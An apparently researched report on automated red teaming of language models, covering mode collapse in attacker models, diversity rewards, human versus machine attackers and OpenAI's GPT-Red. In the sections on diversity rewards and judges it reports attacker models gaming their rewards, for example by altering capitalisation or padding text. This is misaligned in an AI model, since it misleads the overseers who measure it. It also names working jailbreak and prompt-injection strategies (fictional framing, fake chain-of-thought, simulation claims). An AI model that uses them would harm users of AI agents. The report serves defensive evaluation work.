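This calculation doesn't account for how much the attacks differ, so four successes that use the same trick get the same reward as four that use different tricks. Rare families also get few chances to be rewarded. In the invented example with four attack families, 2% of the attacks claim that the task is already done, and 20% of those succeed. About 72% of groups of 16 would contain no such attack, and only 6% would contain a successful one. Luck in the first few rounds can therefore decide which family takes over. Once an attack works every time, all 16 scores are zero after subtracting the average,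 so they provide no training signal toward other attacks.

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained attacker models to write prompt injections. Each model tended to settle on one pattern for every goal, and which pattern it settled on seemed to depend partly on chance, since runs with different random seeds produced different ones. One model was polite and deferential, while another was commanding. The polite model put the same sentences before and after every instruction it received, so an attacker could have copied those sentences and done without the model.

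Mode collapse was more extreme in an early example, *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which trained GPT-2-large to write prompts that would make GPT-3 produce false statements. The reward included a bonus for prompts that differed from others in the same batch. Without the bonus, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. In a similar experiment aimed at getting toxic text from GPT-2-xl, the attacker model trained without the bonus wrote little except the words "would" and "you", and none of the responses were toxic.

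### Measuring the loss over three training runs

Newer attacker models repeat ideas more often than exact words. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) introduced AdvGRPO, which trains an attacker model and its target in alternation, much as OpenAI does with GPT‑Red. Training only the attacker, against a fixed GPT-4.1, raised its single-prompt success rate on AdvBench goals from 23.3% to 79.1%. But its attacks almost always presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel, so this repetition did not depend on training the target as well. The paper gives no diversity scores for the untrained attacker, so it is hard to tell how much variety training removed.

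Tava tried to reproduce the finding and measure the loss of diversity. He ran the experiment three times, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker model and Phi-4-mini as the target. Each of the 12 rounds updated the attacker model twice and the target once. Tava rewarded the attacker model only for successful attacks and suggested no strategies in its instructions. After each update, the attacker model wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals held out of training.

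Let d(b, u) be the average embedding distance between pairs of valid attacks for goal b after u attacker updates. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares this spread with that of the untrained attacker model:

ADR(u) = Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0)

The sums cover every goal with at least two valid attacks both before and after training. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread. Tava decided beforehand to count a run as narrowed if the ADR and its entire 95% confidence interval fell below 0.75 while the attacks remained effective.

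| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after round 12, attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Goals achieved on the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals achieved on the first attempt, after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Largest family's share of successes at the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

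All three runs met the criterion after round 12, when the attacker model had received 24 updates. The success rates in the table are for attacks on the original target, so they measure how much the attacker model improved, regardless of changes in the target.

Diversity did not fall steadily. In Run 1, the ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Run 3 started near 1 and declined. Tava does not explain the early rise, but the attacker model may have been trying alternatives to its original attack patterns before settling on new ones. A team that measured diversity only during the first few updates could have concluded that training broadens the attacks.

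The end point also needs some caution, because Tava did not fix it in advance. He decided to end training after round 12 partly for budget reasons, and only after seeing that the confidence intervals for all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22. ADR fluctuates (in Run 1 it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping at a low point can make the loss look more certain than it is. The final checks used newly generated attacks, but for the same goals, and 47% to 74% of the texts were identical to ones from the previous checkpoint.

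Attack length also affects the result. The attacks roughly doubled in length in Runs 1 and 3, and even before training, longer attacks tended to be closer together in the embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the estimated loss from 37–39% to 28–32%. All three confidence intervals then extend above 0.75 but stay below 1. The attacks probably became less varied, but by less than the main figures suggest.

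Like AdvGRPO's attacker model, Tava's moved towards fiction. Stories and other hypothetical framings accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. But the runs ended with very different mixes of families, with one supplying 79% of successes in Run 1 and four each supplying between 17% and 32% in Run 3. The two runs had the same final ADR, which is possible because ADR compares only attacks on the same goal. The attacker model in Run 3 may have used different families for different goals but repeated similar attacks on each goal. The family labels come from embeddings too, and nobody checked them by hand.

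### Rewarding variety

One remedy is to reward the attacker model for choosing its words less predictably. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this, the attacks became more diverse (self-BLEU fell from 0.42 to 0.30 and average embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34), but the success rate dropped from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacks now involved documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as thrillers, but they still placed the harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A larger reward made the text incoherent. A second method, meant to keep the randomness of word choice steady, left diversity and success almost unchanged.

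In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) rewarded novelty more directly. Each prompt received a higher reward if it differed from everything the attacker model had written so far in training, as measured by word overlap and embeddings. Casper and colleagues' bonus compared prompts only within a batch, so an attacker model could in principle get it by repeating the same varied batch. In tests on GPT-2, the curiosity method drew about as many toxic responses as ordinary reinforcement learning, with more varied prompts. On models trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic responses and its prompts were again more varied. But Hong and colleagues judged variety by word overlap and embeddings, the same kinds of measure they had rewarded.

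In 2024, researchers applied another approach, GFlowNets, to red teaming. GFlowNets train a model to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so an attack that earns half as much as the best one should appear half as often instead of disappearing. However, *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that methods designed to seek diversity often still collapse, because an attacker model that has found some high-reward prompts gains little from exploring further. Its method periodically retrains the target to resist the attacks found so far, which lowers their reward. This raised the cross-attack success rate, a head-to-head measure, from 0.07% to 31.28% against GFlowNets, with 6% more computation.

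Tava's target also learned from the attacks that had beaten it, but the attacker model's attacks still became less varied. The target may have learned too slowly to prevent this. The median attack success rate during training rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, so the attacker model could keep earning rewards without trying other kinds of attacks.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) separated choosing attack goals from generating the attacks. A language model produced thousands of goals, each with its own test of success, so nobody had to design a grid like Rainbow Teaming's. The attacker model then made several attempts at each goal and earned more reward for attacks that differed from its earlier ones. In one version, the researchers removed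 the part of each embedding associated with the goal, so that the reward would depend on style instead of subject.

The table shows results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. Diversity is the average embedding distance, and style diversity is the same measure after removing the part associated with the goal. The success rate is the share of attacks whose responses a general safety classifier flagged.

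| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The new methods recovered much, but not all, of the variety that training for success alone had removed. The figures are averages of three runs that sometimes differed widely, especially for the curiosity reward. People also contributed to the variety, since the language model derived the jailbreak goals from prompts that human red teamers had written for an Anthropic dataset.

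The success rates also overstate how often the attacker model achieved its assigned goals. When it made several attempts at each goal, the general classifier flagged 86% of the responses, but only 3% met the test for the assigned goal. The attacker model had mostly ignored its goals and written whatever would set off the classifier. In the prompt injection experiments, where an attack succeeded only if it met the assigned goal, the same method had a success rate of 42% and a diversity of 0.20, close to the untrained model's 0.23. Varied goals seem to preserve more variety when the attacker model can earn a reward for success only by pursuing them.

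Newer methods try to reward variety in strategy itself. *CoFiBreak* (2026) gives extra reward to strategies that few or none of the other attacks in a group use. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) builds a dictionary of attack patterns and rewards attacks that depart from it. With this reward, a score for how well a fixed reference explains new attacks fell from 0.777 to 0.659 over five phases of training, which suggests that the attacks were becoming less familiar. Without the reward, the score rose from 0.797 to 0.860.

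With the diversity reward, the target in that study also became more resistant to ChatInject, an attack it had not been trained against. ChatInject's success rate fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. But the run with the reward began with a more vulnerable target, and the two runs finished only five percentage points apart, so the benefit is uncertain.

### How attacker models exploit diversity rewards

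Wen and colleagues found that higher diversity scores often did not mean better variety. They trained attacker models with several diversity rewards, based on word overlap, embeddings or a language model's judgment. All the scores below measure similarity, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Diversity reward | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Language model's score | Attack success rate |
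|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language model | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Word overlap and embeddings | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Each reward greatly improved the score it targeted but sometimes had little effect on the others. For example, when the language model's score served as the reward, it fell from 0.96 to zero, while embedding similarity stayed almost the same. The researchers read the attacks and found the same underlying strategy throughout. With the word-overlap reward, the attacker model had changed capital letters and wording. With the embedding reward, it had put an unrelated question before nearly the same injection each time. The language model also rated those attacks as highly varied, with a score of 0.01.

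Beutel and colleagues had seen something similar. Their attacker model could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized long attacks. They also found that attacks from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite seemingly high diversity scores. In both studies, people read examples after training and spotted repetition that the automatic measures had missed, but they did not choose which attacks to run.

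Training several attacker models separately might produce more useful variety than giving one model a diversity reward, since the runs by Wen and colleagues found different strategies. However, hypothetical framing became more common in all three of Tava's runs. If one strategy works much better than the others against a particular target, separate runs may all converge on it.

### When the attacker model refuses

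Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack can look like one. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) compared three models as attackers. Like PersonaTeaming, AutoRed has a model write from the viewpoint of invented people. A second model, the verifier, then predicts how many of six small target models each prompt would defeat. In a trial with a dataset of 50,000, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote 4,512 prompts predicted to defeat at least five targets, the larger Mistral-Large wrote 1,944, and Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote none.

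Diao and colleagues think Llama's stronger safety training is the likely reason, but the counts do not separate refusals from weak attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues give more direct evidence. Qwen3.5-9B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, had a success rate of zero on AdvBench before training. The researchers observed that such models often recognize the task as adversarial and censor themselves, so they added a reward for reasoning that stayed committed to the attack. The self-censorship disappeared after about ten training steps, and the success rate eventually reached 79.1%.

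Removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it a good attacker. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed succeeded on only 14.1% of AdvBench goals. Beutel and colleagues started with a model that had no safety guardrails, because they worried that a model with guardrails might refuse, but its success rate was only 1% or 2% before training.

An attacker model that refuses only certain topics can leave a gap in the test set that nobody notices. For example, if it wrote freely about fraud but refused to write about biological weapons, the test set could be large and have a high success rate but contain nothing on the more dangerous subject. Counting refusals by topic would reveal the gap, but a pipeline that discards refusals as invalid attacks may never count them.

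### Judges and filters with preferences of their own

A judge's mistakes also influence what the attacker model learns. Casper and colleagues first judged GPT-3's statements with a classifier trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims. It marked 95% of the responses to the attacks as false, but many were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. They then paid people to label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, with a third option for statements that were neither clearly true nor clearly false. With a classifier trained on those labels, the attacker model wrote about American politics and drew responses that resembled misinformation. A classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels was as easy to exploit as the first one. Tava acknowledges that his judge's preferences could have contributed to the shift towards hypothetical framing.

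Filters that score prompts before running them can reject far more than human reviewers do. Of 100,000 AutoRed prompts, the verifier gave only 373 a score of five or six and gave 88,564 a zero. On the simpler task of predicting whether a prompt would defeat more than three of the six targets, the verifier was correct for 68% of the prompts it accepted.

The study by Diao and colleagues provides some evidence of how rejected attacks would have performed, which the studies of human reviewers do not. They had a model rewrite prompts that the verifier had scored zero, then ran both the originals and the successful rewrites. Against GPT-4o, the originals succeeded 6% to 10% of the time, compared with 57% to 62% for the rewrites. The verifier therefore identified stronger attacks, but it also gave zeros to some that worked.

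The only originals tested were those that rewriting had improved, so they may not be typical. But if even 1% of the 88,564 prompts that scored zero succeeded, there would be about 890 successes, more than twice the number of prompts that scored five or six. Some of those successes would probably be false. In one of AutoRed's published examples, a dog owner asks which home remedies can replace antibiotics, and a human reviewer might reasonably decide that answering is not a safety failure.

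Other filters build a preference for sensible-looking text into the attacker model's training. In AdvGRPO, GPT-4.1 scores each prompt from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the goal (f), compliance with the attack strategy in the attacker's instructions (c), and coherence (h). The prompt's reward is f × (c + h) / 200, so even a perfectly faithful prompt gets at most half the maximum reward if it scores 0 for compliance or coherence. This could discourage unfamiliar approaches, but it can't be the only cause of lost diversity, since Tava's attacker model also came to produce a narrower range of attacks when it was rewarded only for success.

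AdvGRPO also sets this reward to zero if code blocks, headings or numbered lists suggest that the attacker model is answering the harmful request instead of writing an attack. The rule catches a common mistake, but it could also penalize a real attack that uses one of those formats. Beutel and colleagues penalized long attacks, partly because they judged that ordinary people were more likely to discover short ones. Because this penalty discourages the model from writing long attacks, there may be few for anyone to check later.

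## Do people or machines find more, and what does each miss?

Machines usually find more successful attacks than people, largely because they can make far more attempts. It is less clear whether people or machines find more kinds of failure, and the answer has changed as attacker models have improved. Studies comparing the two also differ in their targets, number of attempts, human testers' skill and definition of success.

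All of these studies compare attackers. None compares human-reviewed attacks with unreviewed ones, so they can't show directly what reviewers add or remove. They can show whether people think of attacks that machines miss, but someone who is good at inventing attacks may still be a poor judge of attacks that a machine generates.

### An even start

Perez and colleagues made an early comparison of human and machine attacks when they introduced automated red teaming in 2022. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and an attack succeeded if a classifier labeled the chatbot's reply offensive. Gopher also wrote the machine attacks, which were questions for opening a conversation. The human attacks were 2,598 opening questions from an existing dataset, whose creators had paid people to provoke chatbots.

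No method was best at both drawing offensive replies and avoiding repetition. When the attacker model had only a one-line instruction, its questions were varied but drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. The version trained hardest to draw them did so more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The human questions fell between the two, and one of the trained versions roughly matched them on both measures.

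The machine generated half a million questions, so even a 3.7% failure rate produced 18,444 failures, seven times the number of questions in the human set. But people had written the human set for an earlier project, while most of the automated methods learned from this chatbot's replies.

Perez and colleagues also noticed that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for any automated method. They took this as a sign that people and machines find different failures. That may be true, but an offensive question and an inoffensive one can expose the same weakness.

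### People with time for a conversation

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest result in favor of people. It tested four defenses on a small Llama 3 model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Two of the defenses, RR and CYGNET, disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model to withstand interference with its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

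The people were experienced, and most had red-teamed at least three leading language models. Up to three of them worked separately on each request, for at most 30 minutes each, and could send as many messages as they liked. The automated side used six existing methods, two of which had access to the model's internal workings. The table shows the share of requests for which each side got a harmful answer.

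| Defense | People | Best automated method | All automated methods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, which may have used a different setup. If the figures are roughly right, automated attacks gave a misleading ranking of the defenses, because CYGNET resisted them better than RR did but was weaker against human attackers.

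However, each automated method had to succeed with a single message, while 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one. Single-message human attacks succeeded on about 6% of the 960 combinations of request and defense, compared with about 22% for the automated methods together. People had no reason to stop at one message, so they could probably have done better than 6% under that limit. Even so, much of their advantage seems to have come from being able to hold a conversation.

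Automated attacks that work over several messages already existed in 2024, but Li and colleagues did not test Crescendo, the one closest to their setup, because its developers had not yet released the code. Their study therefore shows that one common way of testing defenses was too weak, not that machines could not match people.

The judging slightly favored the machines. Both kinds of jailbreak needed approval from GPT-4o and one human reviewer, but human jailbreaks also needed their author's approval. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the human jailbreaks that the human reviewers had passed.

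People also beat the combined automated methods by 25.6 percentage points at recovering biological knowledge that developers had trained a model to forget. But they needed 240 hours for 43 questions. The red teamers' general skill at jailbreaking did not fully make up for their lack of a technical background in biosecurity, and they struggled to succeed within the usual 30 minutes.

### Scripts and persistence

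In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a public platform where users try to make language models reveal secrets or break other rules. When users automated at least part of their work on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they did everything by hand. Both rates count a challenge as solved however many attempts it took.

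Automation here meant that a person ran a script, so the study did not compare people with an attacker model. The 69.5% success rate combines purely automated work, which succeeded 76.9% of the time, with work that mixed scripts and manual attempts, which succeeded 63.1% of the time. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise strategies and use scripts to try out variations. The lower success rate for mixed work doesn't support that advice, but it doesn't refute it either, because users may have switched methods only after getting stuck.

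Persistence could explain much of the gap. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaged eight. In one automated session, the user got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on the 614th attempt, long after most people typing by hand would have given up. The number of requests also helped define the categories, because the researchers' initial rules labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Classifiers and language models then helped sort the rest.

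Skill may have mattered too. Anyone could take part, and 41% of users never solved a challenge. Users who could write a script probably knew more about computer security than those who couldn't. But users also had more reason to automate the hard challenges, which would have lowered the success rate for automation.

Automation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, so the overall result does not depend only on which challenges users chose to automate. In several challenges, however, only a handful of users used automation. Successful manual users were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated work. Their speed may be weak evidence of human insight, because few people would write a script for a puzzle they could solve in a minute or two.

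### GPT‑Red against people

A script tries what its author tells it to try, while an attacker model can learn new approaches from its results. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against opponents that are also improving. The training works roughly like this:

1. GPT‑Red receives a scenario, such as an assistant reading a web page, and the rules for attacking it.
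2. It attacks one of a varied group of defender models, which is trying to do an ordinary task.
3. GPT‑Red earns a reward if it causes a valid failure. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the task.
4. Both models learn from the result.

OpenAI used about as much compute for GPT‑Red as for some of its largest post-training runs. The company says that GPT‑Red has to find more diverse attacks as the defenders improve, but its announcement includes no measure of diversity, so it's unclear how well this pressure prevents mode collapse.

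OpenAI compared GPT‑Red with people using a copy of a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The contest had a $40,000 prize pool and attracted 464 participants of widely varying experience. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which an AI agent used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In each scenario, the participant knew which harmful action to aim for and wrote text that the agent would come across, such as part of an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final message also gave the user no sign of it.

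Participants made 271,588 attempts, and about 3% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT‑Red's 84% success rate against GPT‑5.1 comes from OpenAI's copy of the contest and counts scenarios instead of attempts. GPT‑Red had not trained on any of the scenarios, and people succeeded in 13% of them.

The gap is large but hard to interpret, because OpenAI's announcement omits how many attempts each side made and how skilled the people were. The human figure is also surprisingly low. In the public contest, people succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) even against Claude Opus 4.5, the model that withstood attack in the most scenarios. OpenAI may have used fewer human attempts, different scenarios or stricter scoring. If its human attacks came from the public contest, the figure may also be low because GPT‑5.1 joined partway through and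 received fewer attempts than the other models.

OpenAI also tried GPT‑Red on a vending machine in its office that was run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT‑Red had a description of the system and practiced on a close simulation, where it could see which actions the agent took. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceling another customer's order. The test shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system, but no people attempted the same task for comparison.

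In another test, GPT‑Red stole data from a coding agent in more of the ten scenarios than GPT‑5.5, which OpenAI had only instructed to attack. GPT‑Red's special training therefore seems to have added abilities that a strong general model lacks.

### Why a fair comparison is hard

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran into several of these difficulties when they tried to compare people and a machine as fairly as possible. They held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and built an automated search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote prompt injections based on how earlier ones had performed. Both sides attacked the same 29 AgentDojo scenarios, which covered various defenses and target models. People succeeded in all 29 scenarios and the search in 20 (69%).

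However, the human result counts a scenario as a success if any participant succeeded. More participants make at least one success more likely, just as more attempts do for a machine. The search had only one run per scenario, with up to 800 attempts. If all the scenarios were equally hard, three independent runs would raise its success rate from 69% to 97%. Some scenarios are harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller, but Nasr and colleagues expect extra runs to help considerably.

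The search looks much better when compared with individuals. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. Whether people did better than the search in this study therefore depends on whether a company can call on hundreds of them or only a few.

Comparing people and machines by the number of attempts isn't enough, because each attempt takes a person much longer. People needed fewer attempts than the search, but a machine can make many more and still finish sooner. The success rate can also be misleading in an open contest, because beginners and people who keep resubmitting similar text can lower the average.

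A contest's rules can also distort this share. Nasr and colleagues gave more points for shorter attacks, so participants had a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded. In one scenario, 29% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defense and 44% succeeded with one. The defense is unlikely to have helped the attackers. A different mix of participants, or practice on the undefended version, could explain the increase.

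### What a combined set of attacks adds

If people and machines miss different things, their combined attacks should break more scenarios than either set alone. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Render Before Reading* while evaluating a defense that turns outside text into an image before the target model reads it. The defense works because models are less likely to follow instructions in images.

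Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking four models in 42 AgentDojo banking scenarios, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 (13%) worked against at least one model, with or without the defense. On average, each successful strategy cost about $52 and took 22 minutes of work.

The researchers also used two automated methods. One trained a small model to write short endings for a fixed attack, and the other had an AI agent propose and refine whole attacks. The researchers then ran the attacks from all three sources on every model. The table shows how many of the 42 scenarios had at least one successful attack.

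| Target | No defense: people alone | No defense: people and machines | With defense: people alone | With defense: people and machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT‑5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |

These counts come from the published percentages. Zhang and colleagues report 45 scenarios in the combined set, but their percentages for these four models fit only a total of 42.

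The machines added almost nothing on three of the four models, but they had limited opportunity to do so. Neither automated method developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT‑5.5, so the only machine-written attacks on those two had been developed for other models. On Claude Haiku 4.5 without the defense, people had already broken 41 of the 42 scenarios, which left only one for the machines to add.

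GPT‑5.4 mini is therefore the best test, because the machines had developed attacks against it and people had broken fewer than half of the scenarios. People broke 20 scenarios, and the machines broke another 15. A team that used only the experts would have missed those 15, even after 144 hours of work.

How much the experts added to the machines is still an open question, because Zhang and colleagues give no combined result for the two automated methods alone on these scenarios. To answer it, researchers would have to run only the machine-written attacks and count the scenarios they failed to break.

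### Success, coverage and novelty

The evidence on attack success has shifted towards machines. Li and colleagues found a large human advantage in 2024, but the only automated methods they could test were limited to one message. People still did better collectively in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025. GPT‑Red's newer result strongly favours machines, but it applies to prompt injection and doesn't show that an attacker model would beat experts at long conversations aimed at getting forbidden information.

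A raw count of successes can also mislead, because a few attacks that work against a resistant model may reveal more than many that work against a weak one. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on all the models. The 44 that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded against Opus.

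There is much less evidence on coverage. A contest's 84% success rate measures the share of its scenarios that were broken, not the share of the model's possible failures that were found. All these studies except the one by Perez and colleagues, which counted any offensive reply, gave the attackers their goals in advance, such as getting a harmful question answered or triggering an action. Those studies test whether people or machines are better at causing a failure that somebody has already thought of, but not which are better at noticing a harm that is missing from the list. Experts in medicine, law or another culture may be most useful for noticing such harms.

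People may find broad weaknesses, but the skill seems rare. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Attacks in the largest group told the agent that it was inside a simulation, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups each came from a single participant, so a company that hired a few ordinary testers could easily have missed all four.

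Neither people nor machines have a clear lead in finding new strategies. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks from their automated search. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which introduced the company's earlier work on diverse attacks, describes a similar problem with previous methods, which tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work.

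GPT‑Red may be an exception. OpenAI reports that an early version discovered a new class of prompt injection called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which imitates the target's reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT‑5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT‑5.6 Sol.

However, participants in the public contest used a strategy with the same name. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and "Fake Chain of Thought" had the highest average success rate, at 4.3%. The two versions may differ in detail, because OpenAI's attacks were direct prompt injections, while those in the contest were indirect, meaning they reached the agent through outside material.

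It's unclear whether people or the machine found the idea first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, dates the first contest to the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI says it trained GPT‑Red's predecessors over the six months before July 2026, which would mean people found it first. But OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows that it was already using an automated attacker on its web browser in December 2025. The machine may have contributed mainly by making the idea far more effective. The two success rates can't show whether it did, because one is an average over 13 models and the other is for GPT‑5.1 alone.

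### Is human judgment still essential?

Arguments for keeping people in a central role mostly rely on kinds of judgment that these contests leave out. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should therefore support human judgment instead of replacing it. It compares red teaming with content moderation, where companies have also pushed to automate the work of identifying harmful material. It also warns that automation could give people fewer opportunities to develop their skills.

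Microsoft's AI red team took a similar position in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Automation helped cover more risks, but the team considered people crucial for specialist subjects, harms that depend on language and culture, and judging how a response might affect someone in distress. These lessons draw on wide experience with real products rather than a controlled comparison, and attacker models have improved greatly since then.

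The first argument for relying mainly on machines is scale. OpenAI argues that human exercises take too long to organize and can't supply the number and variety of attacks that training requires. GPT‑Red's results strengthen the case for machines, and the evidence against it dates quickly. Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers could not rely entirely on automated attacks "at least for now", and GPT‑Red appeared nine months later.

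Machines now seem better than people at producing many attacks towards a known goal. People still have to decide which goals matter and whether a strange result is a real failure, and none of the contests gives much evidence that a machine can do this as well as they can. A team could therefore stop asking people to write attacks by hand but still need them to choose what to test and to check the results.

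Developers still pay human attackers. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teaming alongside GPT‑Red, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes red-teaming competitions as a unique way to assess the security of AI systems. The contest's organizers reran it several times between January and August 2026. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection and other leading developers are sponsoring a three-week public competition with large prizes for prompt injections against AI agents in commercial use. This shows developers still expect people to find something worth paying for, though it may partly reflect caution about relying on a single method.

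## What are the safety costs and benefits of removing human review?

The main benefit of removing human review is that a developer can train the target model on as many attacks as the attacker model can write, and can keep changing them as the target improves. But the developer also risks training on invalid attacks, and has to protect a large store of working attacks and a model that can write more.

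### Training on attacks that nobody approved

In the most prominent example, GPT‑Red supplied prompt injections during GPT‑5.6's training, and automatic checks determined whether each one was valid. OpenAI used ordinary code for some checks and language models for others. GPT‑Red received no reward for invalid attacks. OpenAI's researchers judged the checks highly effective but published no error rate.

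GPT‑5.6 Sol, the largest version, failed on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier. OpenAI also reports that ordinary abilities did not suffer. Indirect injections, which are hidden in outside material, succeeded more often, in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

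A smaller experiment suggests why speed matters. OpenAI trained targets against three kinds of attacker: a model that was only given instructions, a similar model that could test its attacks on the target, and a model trained by self-play alongside the target. The target trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant. This loop would be far slower if a person had to approve every attack, because the useful attacks change whenever the target does. But OpenAI did not train a comparison model on attacks that people had reviewed, so the experiment shows the value of an attacker that adapts, but not how much a modest amount of review would have helped or hurt.

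### Does the protection extend to other attackers?

A target may learn to resist one attacker without becoming much harder for others to attack. OpenAI's early self-play runs, with a single defender, often ended in mode collapse. Adding many defenders with different strengths helped. Attacks that had worked against one of nine defenders did not always work against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders.

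OpenAI also kept some of GPT‑Red's attacks out of GPT‑5.6's training. It ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of the agentic coding tasks. GPT‑5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89% in one. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that fewer than 23% of GPT‑Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT‑5.6, compared with more than 90% on an older GPT‑5. The protection extends beyond the training examples, but GPT‑Red also wrote the test attacks.

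OpenAI then tested GPT‑5.6 on a dataset of human-written attacks from the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. The model resisted every attack, but the grader wrongly marked one as a success. However, the attacks were written for older models, and a fixed collection cannot adapt to a new model's weaknesses.

Anthropic, a rival developer, reported less favorable results in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), using attacks from a more recent red-teaming competition. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against GPT‑5.6 Sol and a 20.8% chance against its predecessor, GPT‑5.5. The three versions of GPT‑5.6 also ranked in the opposite order from their ranking in OpenAI's test with GPT‑Red.

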